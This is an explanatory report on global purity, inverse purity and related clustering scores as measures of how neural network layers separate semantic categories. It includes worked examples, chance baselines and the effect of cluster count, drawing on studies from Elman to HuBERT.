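# Cluster purity as a measure of how well a neural network separates semantic categories

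## What does it mean for a network to separate categories?

Cluster purity is a score that compares the groups an algorithm finds in data with the categories people have assigned to the same data. Global purity, the score for the grouping as a whole, is the share of all data points that belong to the most common category in their group. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, apply the score to a network's internal numbers to learn, for example, whether an image network separates cars from buses, or whether a language model separates medical text from other text. Categories can be separate in more than one sense, and purity measures only one of them.

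### From inputs to labelled points

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list that a layer produces for one input, or for one part of an input, is called an activation. In an image classifier, the last activation goes into a simple final step. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) writes this step as Wh(x) + b, where h(x) is the vector of p numbers that the layers produce for an image x. The result is one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the largest score.

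Those p numbers are the coordinates of a point in a p-dimensional space, called the layer's feature space. The distance between two points in this space is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates, whether p is 2 or 2,048.

What counts as one point depends on the network and the analyst. The last block of ResNet-50, an image classifier, produces a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position, one per channel, or about 100,000 numbers per image. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, pooled each grid into one number per channel, making each image one point with 2,048 coordinates. Another analyst might keep the 49 positions as 49 points. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces an activation for every token at every layer, so the word "bank" gives a different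 point in each sentence where it occurs.

To build a labelled cloud, a researcher runs a few thousand inputs through the network, records one layer's activation for each, and labels each activation with its input's category. The network may have been trained on these categories, as image classifiers usually are, or it may have been trained without them, as a language model is trained without labels for which words are nouns.

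### Why inputs of one kind might lie close together

An image classifier learns to separate categories because its final step can draw only flat boundaries, so training pushes the earlier layers to move images of one class to the same side of them. Longer training strengthens this effect. Papyan and colleagues trained networks of three designs on seven image datasets, continuing well after the networks had stopped making errors on their training images. In the last layer, the activations of each class moved closer to their class average, and the class averages moved towards positions where every pair is equally far apart. They named this neural collapse. If h is a point's activation and μ is the average activation of its class, the tightening within classes means that the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over all points shrinks towards zero.

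Neural collapse is a strong reason to expect clusters, but only in the last layer, for the training images and the exact classes that the network was trained to predict. Training puts much less direct pressure on layers halfway through the network to form clusters. Neural collapse also does not group classes into broader categories. When all class averages are equally far apart, cars are no nearer to trucks than to dogs, so vehicles do not form a region of their own.

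Language models need a different explanation because they train on predicting the next token and get no category labels. The usual explanation starts with the distributional hypothesis in linguistics, which holds that words found in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. If the same words follow two contexts, a model can represent both contexts with nearly the same activation. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, studied this using toy sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", with attributes such as "hunts in groups" and "uses sunlight for food". They recorded which words ever follow which contexts in a table, and showed that training in effect breaks this table into its main factors. The strongest factor separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. *Learning Representations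 through Token Prediction* (2026) similarly finds that the distance between two tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them, tracks how much the tokens' contexts differ, as long as the model predicts well and both tokens are frequent enough.

Simple word statistics may be enough to produce such a layout. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that nouns close together in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy of "is-a" relations, also appear near each other in text more often. They derived from this that word vectors should separate broad categories first, such as animals from plants, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. They found this pattern in word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from the words around it, and in the vectors that the language model Gemma 2B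 uses to score possible next tokens.

Long stretches of text almost never repeat, so most contexts in training appear with exactly one next word, and two contexts rarely share the same next word. Under these conditions, neural collapse theory predicts that a network will space its representations of contexts equally, regardless of meaning. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) tested this prediction with artificial languages in *Structure Before Collapse*. In one language, each of 800 inputs combined one of two colours, one of four shapes and a meaningless identification number. Each of the eight colour and shape pairs had its own label, unrelated to the others. Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or a shape lay closer together in the last layer, although nothing in the labels linked "red circle" to "red square". In the larger models, this grouping later faded towards the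 equal spacing that the theory predicts. It is therefore reasonable to expect similar inputs to lie close together, but this depends on the layer and on how long the network has trained.

### Clusters, boundaries and use

When someone reports that a layer separates cars from buses, they may mean that a clustering algorithm, given the positions of the points but not their labels, puts cars and buses in different clusters. Purity tests this claim.

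Researchers may instead mean that a flat boundary exists with the cars on one side and everything else on the other. The standard test is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict the category from the activations without changing the network. Alain and Bengio trained probes at many points in ResNet-50. The probes got 99% of images wrong from the raw pixels and 31% wrong after the last block, with an almost steady fall in between. The error fell because the later layers made the information about the image easier for a linear classifier to use. They couldn't add new information about the image, since a layer can only pass on or lose what it receives.

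A probe uses the category labels to find the direction that best fits them, while a clustering algorithm works without labels, so their results can differ. If two categories form long, thin, parallel strips, a straight line separates them perfectly, but an algorithm that looks for two compact groups may well cut both strips across the middle. If there are three tight clusters in a row, a clustering algorithm easily finds the middle one, but no single flat boundary separates it from the other two.

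Probes also need controls. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits were enough to reduce probe error from 8% to 2%. A probe can also score well by memorising a label for each word. To correct for this, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, train a second probe on labels assigned to words at random and subtract its score from the real probe's score.

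The strongest interpretation is that the network uses the category, so that its answer depends on the activation marking the input as a car. Neither clusters nor probes can establish this. Belinkov (2022) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately from the network, so its success shows that the activations correlate with the category but leaves open whether the network's predictions involve it. To find out, researchers delete the relevant directions from the activations, or copy activations from one run of the network into another, and check whether the output changes. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, could read the depth of nesting from small bracket-matching networks, but deleting the directions that carried it hardly affected the predictions. The animal–plant split in word2vec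 also shows that a neat arrangement of categories can come from word statistics, without any mechanism specifically for handling those categories.

### How an algorithm divides the points

An algorithm has to partition the activations into clusters, assigning each point to exactly one, because they don't come already grouped. Different algorithms use different definitions of a cluster.

K-means represents each cluster by its centre. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres, often at random. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Each round never increases the total squared distance between points and their centres, so the algorithm always stops, though not always at the best solution. Analysts therefore usually run it from several starting positions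 and keep the best result. K-means suits compact, roundish groups of similar size and tends to split long or curved ones.

A Gaussian mixture treats the cloud as a sample from several overlapping bell-shaped distributions. Each has its own centre μ, its own spread S in every direction and its own share π of the points, so the density at x is π₁N(x; μ₁, S₁) + … + π_K N(x; μ_K, S_K), where N is the bell curve. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how likely each distribution is to have produced each point and adjusting the distributions to match. A point may be 70% likely to belong to one cluster and 30% to another; to get a partition, the analyst assigns it to the more likely one. The clusters can be stretched, tilted and unequal in size, which k-means handles badly. But in 2,048 dimensions, the spread of a single distribution takes about two million numbers to describe, far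 too many to estimate reliably from a few thousand points, so analysts either restrict the shapes or reduce the number of dimensions first.

Hierarchical clustering usually starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. The merges form a tree, and cutting the tree at some height gives a partition, with fewer and larger clusters the higher the cut. The analyst must choose how to measure the distance between clusters with more than one point. It can be the distance between their nearest points, the distance between their farthest points, or the average distance over all pairs, and the resulting trees can differ considerably. For example, using the nearest points lets a thin chain of stray points join two groups that are otherwise far apart.

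Analysts face some choices whichever clustering algorithm they use. Ordinary straight-line distance depends on the lengths of the activation vectors as well as their directions, while cosine distance depends only on direction. The number of clusters is rarely obvious from the data. Many analysts also reduce the number of dimensions beforehand, either by keeping the directions in which the points vary most or by using a method such as UMAP, which produces a low-dimensional map designed to keep neighbours together but can distort larger distances. The purity score therefore depends on the procedure as well as the network, and two careful analysts can get different clusters and different scores from the same activations.

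Analysts normally cluster the positions without the labels, then use the labels only to score the result. The score is informative because the algorithm had no access to the categories when it formed the clusters. Some methods use label information before clustering. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) start with an image in which someone has outlined an object, such as a car. They look for the weighted sum of a layer's channels that best reproduces the outline. The list of weights, called a local concept embedding (LoCE), becomes the point for that image. They then apply Gaussian mixtures and hierarchical clustering to these points. The clustering step still uses no labels, but the points already depend on which object someone outlined.

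### Elman's nouns and verbs

Researchers were clustering activations decades before today's language models. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) clustered the activations of a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and takes its own previous activation as input, which serves as a kind of memory. Jeffrey Elman had introduced this design, and his own experiment with it is the classic example of clustering activations.

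Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. He joined them into one stream of about 27,000 words with no breaks between sentences. Each word entered the network as a string of 31 bits, with a different single bit switched on for each word, so nothing in the input made "cat" more like "mouse" than like "smash". Elman trained the network, which had a hidden layer of 150 units, to predict the next word. After six passes through the stream, he froze the weights, ran the stream through once more and saved the hidden layer's activations at each step. He then averaged the activations for each distinct word and applied hierarchical clustering to the 29 averages.

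The tree had two main branches, one for verbs and one for nouns. The verbs divided by whether they always, sometimes or never took a direct object. Among the nouns, animate things split from inanimate ones, people from animals, and large animals from small ones. Breakable objects and food formed their own groups. Elman then replaced "man" throughout with an invented word, "zog", and ran the new sentences through the frozen network. "Zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had held.

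In a footnote, Elman reports Tony Plate's warning that averaging activations over contexts could make the words of a category look alike even in a network that had learned nothing. A hidden activation in this kind of network depends heavily on the words just before, and words of one category tend to follow the same words. Elman responded by clustering all of the roughly 27,000 individual activations. The main branches were the same, and no occurrence of any word landed in another word's branch. This addresses the concern about averaging, but only running an untrained network through the same steps could show how much of the tree came from learning.

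Elman judged the result by reading a tree with 29 labels. Reading a tree is impractical with a hundred thousand activations, so researchers need a numerical measure instead.

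## How is global purity calculated?

Global purity is the share of points that belong to the most common category in their cluster. The calculation uses only each point's cluster and category. The points' positions matter only while the algorithm is forming the clusters, so two tight clusters far apart get the same score as two loose clusters that almost touch, provided they contain the same labels.

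### The two formulas

Write |Q| for the number of points in a cluster Q, and |Q ∩ C| for the number of those points that belong to category C. The purity of a single cluster is the share of its most common category:

cluster purity of Q = (largest |Q ∩ C| over all categories C) / |Q|

Let N be the number of points in all the clusters together. Global purity adds up the same largest counts and divides once, by N:

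global purity = (sum over all clusters Q of the largest |Q ∩ C|) / N

The second formula is an average of the first, weighted by each cluster's share of the points, |Q|/N. Multiplying a cluster's purity by this weight cancels |Q| and leaves its largest category count divided by N, which is what the cluster contributes to the second formula. If two categories tie for most common in a cluster, choosing either one gives the same result.

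Global purity is also the highest accuracy possible when guessing a point's category from its cluster alone. Guessing category C for every point in cluster Q is right for |Q ∩ C| points, so the best guess for each cluster is its most common category.

This accuracy is inflated because the same points both determine the rule and test it. A cluster of three points drawn at random from three equally common categories has an average purity of 63%, since two of the three often match by chance. But guessing that a fourth random point belongs to the cluster's most common category would be right only a third of the time. The effect is strongest in small clusters, where one or two points can determine the most common category.

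### An example with 60 activations

Suppose a layer produces 60 activations, 20 each for images of cars, buses and trucks, and an algorithm groups them into three clusters.

| Cluster | Cars | Buses | Trucks | Size | Cluster purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2 | 6 | 26 | 18/26 ≈ 0.69 |
| 2 | 1 | 17 | 4 | 22 | 17/22 ≈ 0.77 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 10/12 ≈ 0.83 |

The three clusters are named "car", "bus" and "truck", and these names are correct for 18 + 17 + 10 = 45 of the 60 points, so global purity is 45/60 = 0.75. The plain average of the three cluster purities is slightly higher, about 0.77, because it weights all clusters equally and the purest cluster is also the smallest.

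Global purity is a single number for the whole partition, so it doesn't show the large differences between categories that are visible in the table. The cluster names are correct for 18 of the 20 cars and 17 of the 20 buses, but for only 10 of the 20 trucks. A category can fail completely without purity falling much. If one cluster held all the cars with 8 trucks, and another held all the buses with the remaining 12 trucks, no cluster would be named "truck" and every truck would count as an error, but purity would still be 40/60, or 0.67.

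Purity also depends only on the largest count in each row. Cluster 1 would have the same purity whether its eight other points were all trucks or were four buses and four trucks. The first case would suggest a specific confusion between cars and trucks, while the second would look more like general noise.

### Fragmented categories and inverse purity

If we split cluster 1 into one part with 10 cars, 1 bus and 3 trucks and another with 8 cars, 1 bus and 3 trucks, both parts are still mostly cars. The formula allows several clusters to have the same name, so both are named "car", and the names still match 10 + 8 + 17 + 10 = 45 points. Purity stays at 0.75, although most of the cars are now in two clusters instead of one.

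Inverse purity does reflect the change. It is the same calculation with clusters and categories exchanged, so it counts each category's points in the cluster that holds the most of them, adds up these counts and divides by N.

inverse purity = (sum over all categories C of the largest |Q ∩ C| over all clusters Q) / N

Before the split, the largest groups are 18 cars, 17 buses and 10 trucks, so inverse purity is also 45/60, or 0.75. After the split, the largest group of cars has 10 members, so inverse purity falls to (10 + 17 + 10)/60 = 37/60, about 0.62.

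So purity can show that clusters are mostly unmixed, but not that a category occupies one region of the feature space. A network may represent near and distant cars differently enough that they form separate clusters, and an analyst looking for such subtypes would not want to penalise the split. But an analyst who claims that the layer has a single "car" region needs inverse purity, or at least a count of the clusters named "car". In the example, the labels reveal no subtype that the split separates out, since both parts contain the same mixture of cars, buses and trucks.

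Inverse purity is also limited, because it considers only the cluster containing the most members of each category. If that cluster contains 10 of the 20 cars, the score is the same whether the other 10 share one cluster or are scattered over ten. The score also reaches its maximum of 1 when all the points are in a single cluster, since no category is then split.

Purity and inverse purity can diverge widely on speech data. *HuBERT* (2021), which introduced the speech network of that name, reports both scores for k-means clusters of very short slices of recordings. The labels were phones, the individual sounds of speech. As a baseline, the researchers clustered standard acoustic measurements instead of network activations. With 100 clusters, this baseline had a purity of 0.335 and an inverse purity of 0.099. With 500 clusters, purity rose only to 0.356, while inverse purity fell to 0.031.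 This means that, on average, the cluster with the most examples of a given phone held about 10% of them in the first case and about 3% in the second. Some of that fall is unavoidable because there are 500 clusters and only a few dozen phones.

### Scoring both directions in a bird classifier

*Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018), an early interpretability study, used both scores to test whether people's visual concepts line up with a network's features. The researchers started with an image classifier trained to recognise bird species. For each of 12 species, they attached a small network that compressed 4,096 of the classifier's numbers into five features while keeping almost the same accuracy. They made heat maps showing which part of a picture activated each important feature. Five people sorted the maps for each species into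 groups that made sense to them and named the groups, for example "eye" or "wing".

Human annotators made the clusters here, and each map's category was the feature that had produced it. The researchers assigned each human concept to its most common feature and counted the maps that feature had produced. This measures purity if the concepts are treated as the clusters, and it ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 across species and annotators. The researchers also assigned each feature to its most common concept to measure inverse purity, which ranged from 0.30 to 0.86.

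The second score was usually lower. For the Laysan albatross, the two scores averaged 0.66 and 0.41 over the five annotators, though for the red-winged blackbird both averaged 0.77. A concept such as "eye" tended to come mostly from one feature, but that feature also responded to other things that people named differently. The gap alone doesn't show that the features were muddled. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues point out that often only two or three features mattered for a species, fewer than the number of concepts people created, so some features had to cover several concepts.

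The scores also leave out every map that an annotator did not name, roughly 20% to 40% of the maps for most species, often because the highlighted region looked like noise. They exclude groups with fewer than three images as well. Both scores therefore describe only the maps that people could interpret and group, and they might have been lower if the annotators had been forced to place every map. Purity scores from clustering algorithms that set outliers aside are likewise hard to interpret without knowing how many points the analyst dropped before dividing by N.

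### From documents to activations

Researchers used purity to evaluate document clustering before interpretability researchers adopted it. In *Criterion Functions for Document Clustering*, Zhao and Karypis (2001) define the purity of one cluster, then define "overall purity" as the sum of these values weighted by cluster size. They compared eight clustering objectives on 15 collections of 878 to 11,162 documents, with categories that included newspaper topics such as baseball and hockey. They divided each collection into 5, 10, 15 and 20 clusters. Because scores tended to improve with more clusters, they compared each objective with the best one for the same collection and number of clusters instead of averaging the raw scores.

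Hamidi-Haines and colleagues cite the standard textbook on searching document collections, by Manning, Raghavan and Schütze (2008), for their definition of purity. Its online section, Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering*, gives the example of a search for "jaguar", whose results should fall into three groups: the car, the animal and the operating system. Testing whether a clustering helps real users is expensive, so researchers compare it with categories assigned by human judges. Purity is the accuracy obtained by assigning every point in a cluster to that cluster's most frequent category. In the textbook's example, 17 points are divided into three clusters whose largest categories have 5, 4 and 3 members, so purity is 12/17, or about 0.71. The textbook also says that bad clusterings score close to 0, which is misleading because purity can never be lower than the largest category's share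 of all the points.

To study a network, researchers keep the clustering method fixed and use purity to compare layers or networks, whereas in document clustering they usually kept the descriptions of the documents fixed and compared clustering methods. In 2021, *HuBERT* ran k-means on the activations of each layer in two successive versions of the network. In the first version, the clusters matched the phones best around the sixth of twelve layers, and the match became much worse in the last few. In the second version, the match generally improved with depth. The best layer of the second version had higher purity than the best layer of the first, but slightly lower inverse purity, so the two scores ranked the versions differently. This mattered in practice because the researchers used the clusters from one version as training targets for the next.

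The name "global purity" comes from Mikriukov and colleagues' work on local concept embeddings, described earlier, in which each point is a vector fitted to pick out one kind of object in one image. They use "global" to distinguish the score of a whole partition from the purity of one cluster. The formula is the same as Zhao and Karypis's overall purity, with embeddings in place of documents. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend global purity for comparing how well different layers and models separate concepts.

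They also use the purities of individual clusters to find concepts that a network confuses. They cluster the embeddings of several concepts together, pick out the clusters with low purity, and look at which concepts are most common in them. This recovers some of the information that is lost in the global score, such as whether a mixed cluster contains bicycles and motorcycles or bears and capybaras.

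### Different scores with the same name

Papers name purity scores inconsistently, so comparing scores across papers requires checking the formulas. "Cluster purity" has at least three meanings. Mikriukov and colleagues use it for the purity of one cluster, as this report does. Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*, use it for an average over all clusters in which every cluster counts equally. *HuBERT* uses it for inverse purity, and uses "phone purity" for the score usually called purity. This usage has spread to other speech research, such as *A Simple HMM with Self-Supervised Representations for Phone Segmentation* (2024).

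Global purity is the chance that a randomly chosen point matches its cluster's name, while the equal-weight average is the expected purity of a randomly chosen cluster. The two can differ widely when cluster sizes are very different. Suppose that 58 of the 60 vehicles are in one cluster, with 20 cars, 20 buses and 18 trucks, and the other two trucks are in a second cluster. Global purity is 22/60, about 0.37, because the large cluster is so mixed. The equal-weight average is about 0.67, because the small, pure cluster counts as much as the large one.

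The two versions give the same result when all clusters are the same size or equally pure. Sam and colleagues used a form of k-means that keeps clusters similar in size, so their figures should be close to the weighted version. For algorithms that produce a few huge clusters and many tiny ones, the difference could change the conclusion. Splitting a cluster can also change the equal-weight average while leaving global purity unchanged. When cluster 1 in the vehicle example splits, the average falls from about 0.77 to 0.75, although the names fit the same points as before.

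People also sometimes use "purity" for the accuracy of a one-to-one matching, in which each cluster gets a different category as its name. An algorithm, often the Hungarian algorithm, finds the pairing that labels the most points correctly. In the original three vehicle clusters, the best pairing labels 45 of the 60 points correctly, so the result is again 0.75. After the split, only one of the two car clusters can keep the name "car". The best pairing gives that name to the cluster with 10 cars, and all the points in the other car cluster count as errors, so the result is 37/60.

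That happens to equal the inverse purity, but the two can differ. If all 60 vehicles are in one cluster, inverse purity is 1, but a one-to-one matching pairs that cluster with only one category, so the matched accuracy is 20/60. Matched accuracy can never be higher than purity or inverse purity, because it counts points in the same way but allows fewer ways to pair clusters with categories. It differs most from purity when there are many more clusters than categories. If every vehicle had its own cluster, purity would be 1, but only three of the 60 clusters could be matched to a category, so the matched accuracy would be 0.05.

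Hamidi-Haines and colleagues used purity to compare concepts with features, and one-to-one matching to see whether two annotators had formed the same concepts. On average, the matching covered 78% of the heat maps that both annotators had named. When they allowed one person's concept to match several of the other's, coverage rose to 91%. Much of the apparent disagreement came from one person dividing the maps more finely than the other, which one-to-one matching counts as error.

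"Homogeneity" is another name to check. In clustering research, it normally means that clusters don't mix categories, while "completeness" means that each category stays together. *V-Measure* (Rosenberg and Hirschberg, 2007) builds a score from these two properties. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) gives purity its usual formula but uses "homogeneity" for inverse purity, which is closer to completeness. Elsewhere, it uses the ordinary meaning, describing clusters that wrongly merge several classes as "non-homogeneous". *HOLE* also combines purity and inverse purity into one score, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. For the vehicles, this combined score falls from 0.75 to 0.71 when cluster 1 splits, so it penalises fragmentation only mildly.

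## How does the number of clusters affect purity?

Purity usually rises with the number of clusters, regardless of what the network has learned. Splitting a cluster can raise purity but never lower it, and purity is 1 when every point has its own cluster. An analyst who compares a partition into 10 clusters with one into 100 therefore has to work out how much of the difference in purity comes from the number of clusters alone.

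### Splitting never lowers purity

A refinement is a partition made from another by splitting clusters and never merging them. Take one cluster Q whose most common category is C, and split it into two parts, Q₁ and Q₂. Every point of C that was in Q is now in one of the parts, so

|Q ∩ C| = |Q₁ ∩ C| + |Q₂ ∩ C|

The largest category count in Q₁ is at least |Q₁ ∩ C|, because C is one of the categories counted. The same holds for Q₂, so together the two parts contribute at least as many correctly named points as Q did. The total N stays the same, so global purity can't fall. Any refinement is a series of such splits, so it can't lower global purity either.

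Purity stays the same if C is still the most common category in both parts, or ties for it. This happened earlier when the cluster of 18 cars, 2 buses and 6 trucks split into two clusters that were both mostly cars. Purity rises if another category outnumbers C in either part. Suppose the same cluster instead splits into one part with the 18 cars and 2 buses and another with the 6 trucks. Its contribution rises from 18 to 18 + 6 = 24, and global purity rises from 45/60 = 0.75 to 51/60 = 0.85. Inverse purity stays at 0.75 because the largest group of trucks is still the 10 in cluster 3. Athreya and Rosen also prove that splitting can never raise inverse purity.

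With one vehicle per cluster, purity is 1 but inverse purity is 3/60 = 0.05. Stanford NLP concludes that an analyst can't use purity to weigh the quality of a clustering against the number of clusters.

Athreya and Rosen's results come close to this extreme. They ran 200 photographs from ten categories through an image classifier and applied hierarchical clustering to each layer, using the labels to choose where to cut the tree. The first layer had a purity of 1.00 with about 199 clusters, and the last had 0.96 with about 33. By purity alone, the first layer looks better, although nearly every image there is in its own cluster. Inverse purity was 0.05 in the first layer and 0.87 in the last.

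Purity can also stay high when a classifier performs worse, if the number of clusters grows. When Athreya and Rosen added strong noise to the photographs, the classifier's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 68.3%, but purity in the last layer fell only from 0.96 to 0.95. The number of clusters had risen from 33 to 128. The categories had split into small, mostly unmixed clusters, which lowered inverse purity from 0.87 to 0.37.

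### Why k-means can score lower with more clusters

The proof applies directly to hierarchical clustering, because a lower cut through the same tree always splits clusters. But k-means computes each clustering from scratch, so a run with 15 clusters may have quite different boundaries from a run with 10.

Adding clusters can lower purity. Suppose twelve evenly spaced points lie in a row, six cars followed by six buses. With two clusters, the best k-means solution cuts the row in the middle, and purity is 1. With three clusters, the best solution puts four points in each, so the middle cluster contains two cars and two buses, and purity falls to (4 + 2 + 4)/12, or 0.83. With four clusters of three points, purity is 1 again. The partition into three could lower purity because, unlike the partition into four, it doesn't simply subdivide the original two clusters.

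The starting positions used in k-means can also change the score, though this matters less in large datasets. *HuBERT* ran k-means ten times for each setting and measured how much of the uncertainty about a speech sound disappears once the cluster is known. The standard deviation across runs was never more than about one percentage point. Still, a drop in purity like the one from 10 to 15 clusters in the language model GPT-2 would contradict the proof only if the 15 clusters came from splitting the 10.

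In practice the trend is usually upwards. Kothari, Gangwar and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Multi-Speaker Unit Vocoders*, applied k-means to activations from a speech network and compared the clusters with phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. They also trained a second network to turn sequences of cluster numbers back into speech, and measured how many errors a speech recogniser made in transcribing the result. These are their figures for Hindi, with the error rates from the version that received only the cluster numbers:

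| Clusters | Purity | Inverse purity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.291 | 0.126 | 69.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.338 | 0.088 | 53.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.398 | 0.070 | 39.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.477 | 0.053 | 29.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 25.3% |

The falling error rate is good evidence that the extra clusters kept more of the information in the speech, since the recogniser's errors don't depend on how anyone names the clusters. But purity would probably rise somewhat even if the extra clusters had nothing to do with phonemes. Kothari and colleagues don't report a chance baseline, so we can't tell from the table how much of the rise from 0.291 to 0.522 comes from the number of clusters alone.

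### The ceiling with fewer clusters than categories

Too few clusters cause the opposite problem, because they keep purity low even when the network separates the categories perfectly. Suppose there are J categories of equal size, each with N/J points, and K clusters, with K smaller than J. No cluster can contain more than N/J points of its most common category. The K clusters together therefore have at most K × N/J correctly named points, and dividing by N gives

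global purity ≤ K/J

With ten equal categories and five clusters, the highest possible purity is 0.5. The earlier split of the 60 vehicles into two clusters had a purity of 40/60, or 2/3, which was the highest possible with two clusters.

When categories differ in size, purity with K clusters can be at most the combined share of points in the K largest categories. This is because K clusters can be named after at most K categories, and only points from those categories can count as correct.

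A low purity may be a good result if it is close to the maximum possible for that number of clusters. With five clusters and ten equal categories, the maximum is 0.5, so a purity of 0.48 means that five of the categories together have 96% of their points in clusters named after them. With ten clusters, the maximum is 1, and the same purity would mean that 52% of all points are in clusters named after another category.

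### How much purity comes from chance

Suppose 1,000 points are half cars and half buses, and we shuffle the labels so that the clusters are unrelated to the categories. The average purity is still above 0.5, because purity counts whichever category happens to be more common in each cluster.

With 500 clusters of two points each, purity averages about 0.75. If the first point in a cluster is a car, 499 of the other 999 points are also cars, so the second point matches it with a probability of almost exactly one half. A matching pair contributes two correctly named points and a mixed pair contributes one, so the average is about 1.5 per cluster, or 750 of the 1,000 points.

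The same method works for clusters of four. If we treat the labels as coin tosses, there are 16 equally likely patterns. All four labels agree in two of them, split three to one in eight, and split evenly in six. The average largest count is (2 × 4 + 8 × 3 + 6 × 2)/16 = 2.75, so chance purity is 2.75/4, or about 0.69.

For larger clusters there is a convenient approximation. The share of cars in a random cluster of m points typically differs from one half by an amount that shrinks with the square root of m, which makes chance purity roughly 0.5 + 0.4/√m. For 1,000 points in clusters of equal size, shuffling gives these averages:

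| Clusters | Points per cluster | Chance purity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.00 |

(Tossing a coin for each label, instead of shuffling exactly 500 of each, gives 0.52 for two clusters.)

Chance purity depends mostly on the number of points per cluster. A hundred clusters give a chance purity of 0.62 with 1,000 points but only about 0.51 with 100,000, so collecting more activations removes most of the problem. Chance purity also depends on how evenly the points are divided among the clusters. Ten clusters of 100 points score 0.54 by chance, while one cluster of 991 points and nine single points score about 0.51.

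Chance purity, the average purity of a random assignment, is higher than the majority floor, which is the share of the largest category. The gap is large when the clusters are small. The two are easy to confuse. *Model-based clustering for populations of networks* (2018), which sorts whole graphs into M groups of equal size, plots the majority floor, 1/M, as the purity of a random assignment.

### Fixing the number of clusters, or varying it

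The simplest remedy is to give every layer or network the same number of clusters. Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning*, consider purity valid only for comparisons where the number of clusters is the same. *HuBERT* calls it "less meaningful" when the numbers differ. Strehl (2002), in *External (model-free, semi-supervised) Quality*, found that a score based on entropy is also biased towards many clusters, so switching to that score doesn't help. The entropy score takes account of all the categories in a cluster, while purity counts only the largest.

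A fair comparison of purity between layers requires the same points and categories as well as the same number of clusters. Even then, chance purity can differ, because one layer may produce clusters of similar size while another produces one giant cluster and many tiny ones.

The number of clusters can also change which layer has the higher purity. Suppose one layer arranges six cars and six buses in the evenly spaced row from before. Another layer forms three tight groups: the six buses, three cars a short way from them, and three cars much further away. With two clusters, k-means merges the nearer cars with the buses in the second layer, so its purity is 9/12 = 0.75, while the first layer's is 1. With three clusters, the second layer's purity is 1 and the first layer's is 0.83.

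Analysts can account for the effect of cluster count by computing purity over a range of counts and comparing the curves. If one layer scores higher at every count, the conclusion doesn't depend on the count. If the curves cross, the analyst has to say which count suits the question and why. Setting the range in advance is safer, because picking the count with the best score after looking at the labels favors partitions that match the labels by chance.

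How much the score rises as clusters are added is also informative. *HuBERT* compares 100 and 500 clusters of the same speech, using the share of uncertainty about the phone that knowing the cluster removes. Like purity, this share can't fall when clusters split. It rose from 25.3% to 28.7% for standard acoustic measurements, and from 57.5% to 68.6% for activations from the network's sixth layer. The effect of chance should be similar for both, because the numbers of clusters and speech slices were the same. Chance therefore can't explain most of the network's 11-point gain, since the acoustic measurements gained only about three points.

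### Shuffling the labels

A more direct approach is to measure chance purity on the clusters themselves. The analyst keeps the clusters fixed, shuffles the category labels among the points, renames each cluster after its new most common category, and computes purity. The average over a few hundred shuffles is the chance purity, and the spread shows how unusual the real score is.

De Vries, Geva and Trotman (2012), in *Document Clustering Evaluation*, subtract such a baseline from the score and call the result "divergence from a random baseline". To compute the baseline, they randomly assign the documents to clusters of the same sizes as the real ones, which is equivalent to shuffling the labels, and score the result in the same way. A partition with one document per cluster then correctly scores 1 − 1 = 0.

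They tested the correction on clusterings of 146,225 Wikipedia articles that research groups had submitted to a 2010 competition. The articles belonged to 36 categories, and the clusterings had roughly 50 to 1,000 clusters. After the correction, a deliberately random submission had a purity of zero at every number of clusters. The correction had its most striking effect on another measure, which rewards a clustering for gathering the documents relevant to a search into few clusters. One group's method, which produced several large clusters and many small ones, scored very well on this measure before the correction but no better than random assignment after it.

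De Vries and colleagues also give a formula that doesn't quite match their procedure. It sets the probability of a category in a random cluster to the category's share of all documents. For categories of 10, 20 and 30 documents, the largest share is 0.5, the majority floor. One-document clusters have a perfect purity of 1, so subtracting 0.5 would still leave this useless partition with a score of 0.5. The shuffled partition therefore needs the full purity calculation, including the step that names each cluster after its most common category.

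Subtracting chance purity doesn't put results for different numbers of clusters on the same scale. A purity of 0.80 is 0.26 above chance with ten clusters of 100 points, but only 0.05 above chance with 500 clusters of two. Since purity can't exceed 1, the largest possible differences are 0.46 and 0.25. Adjusted versions of other agreement measures also divide by the largest possible difference.

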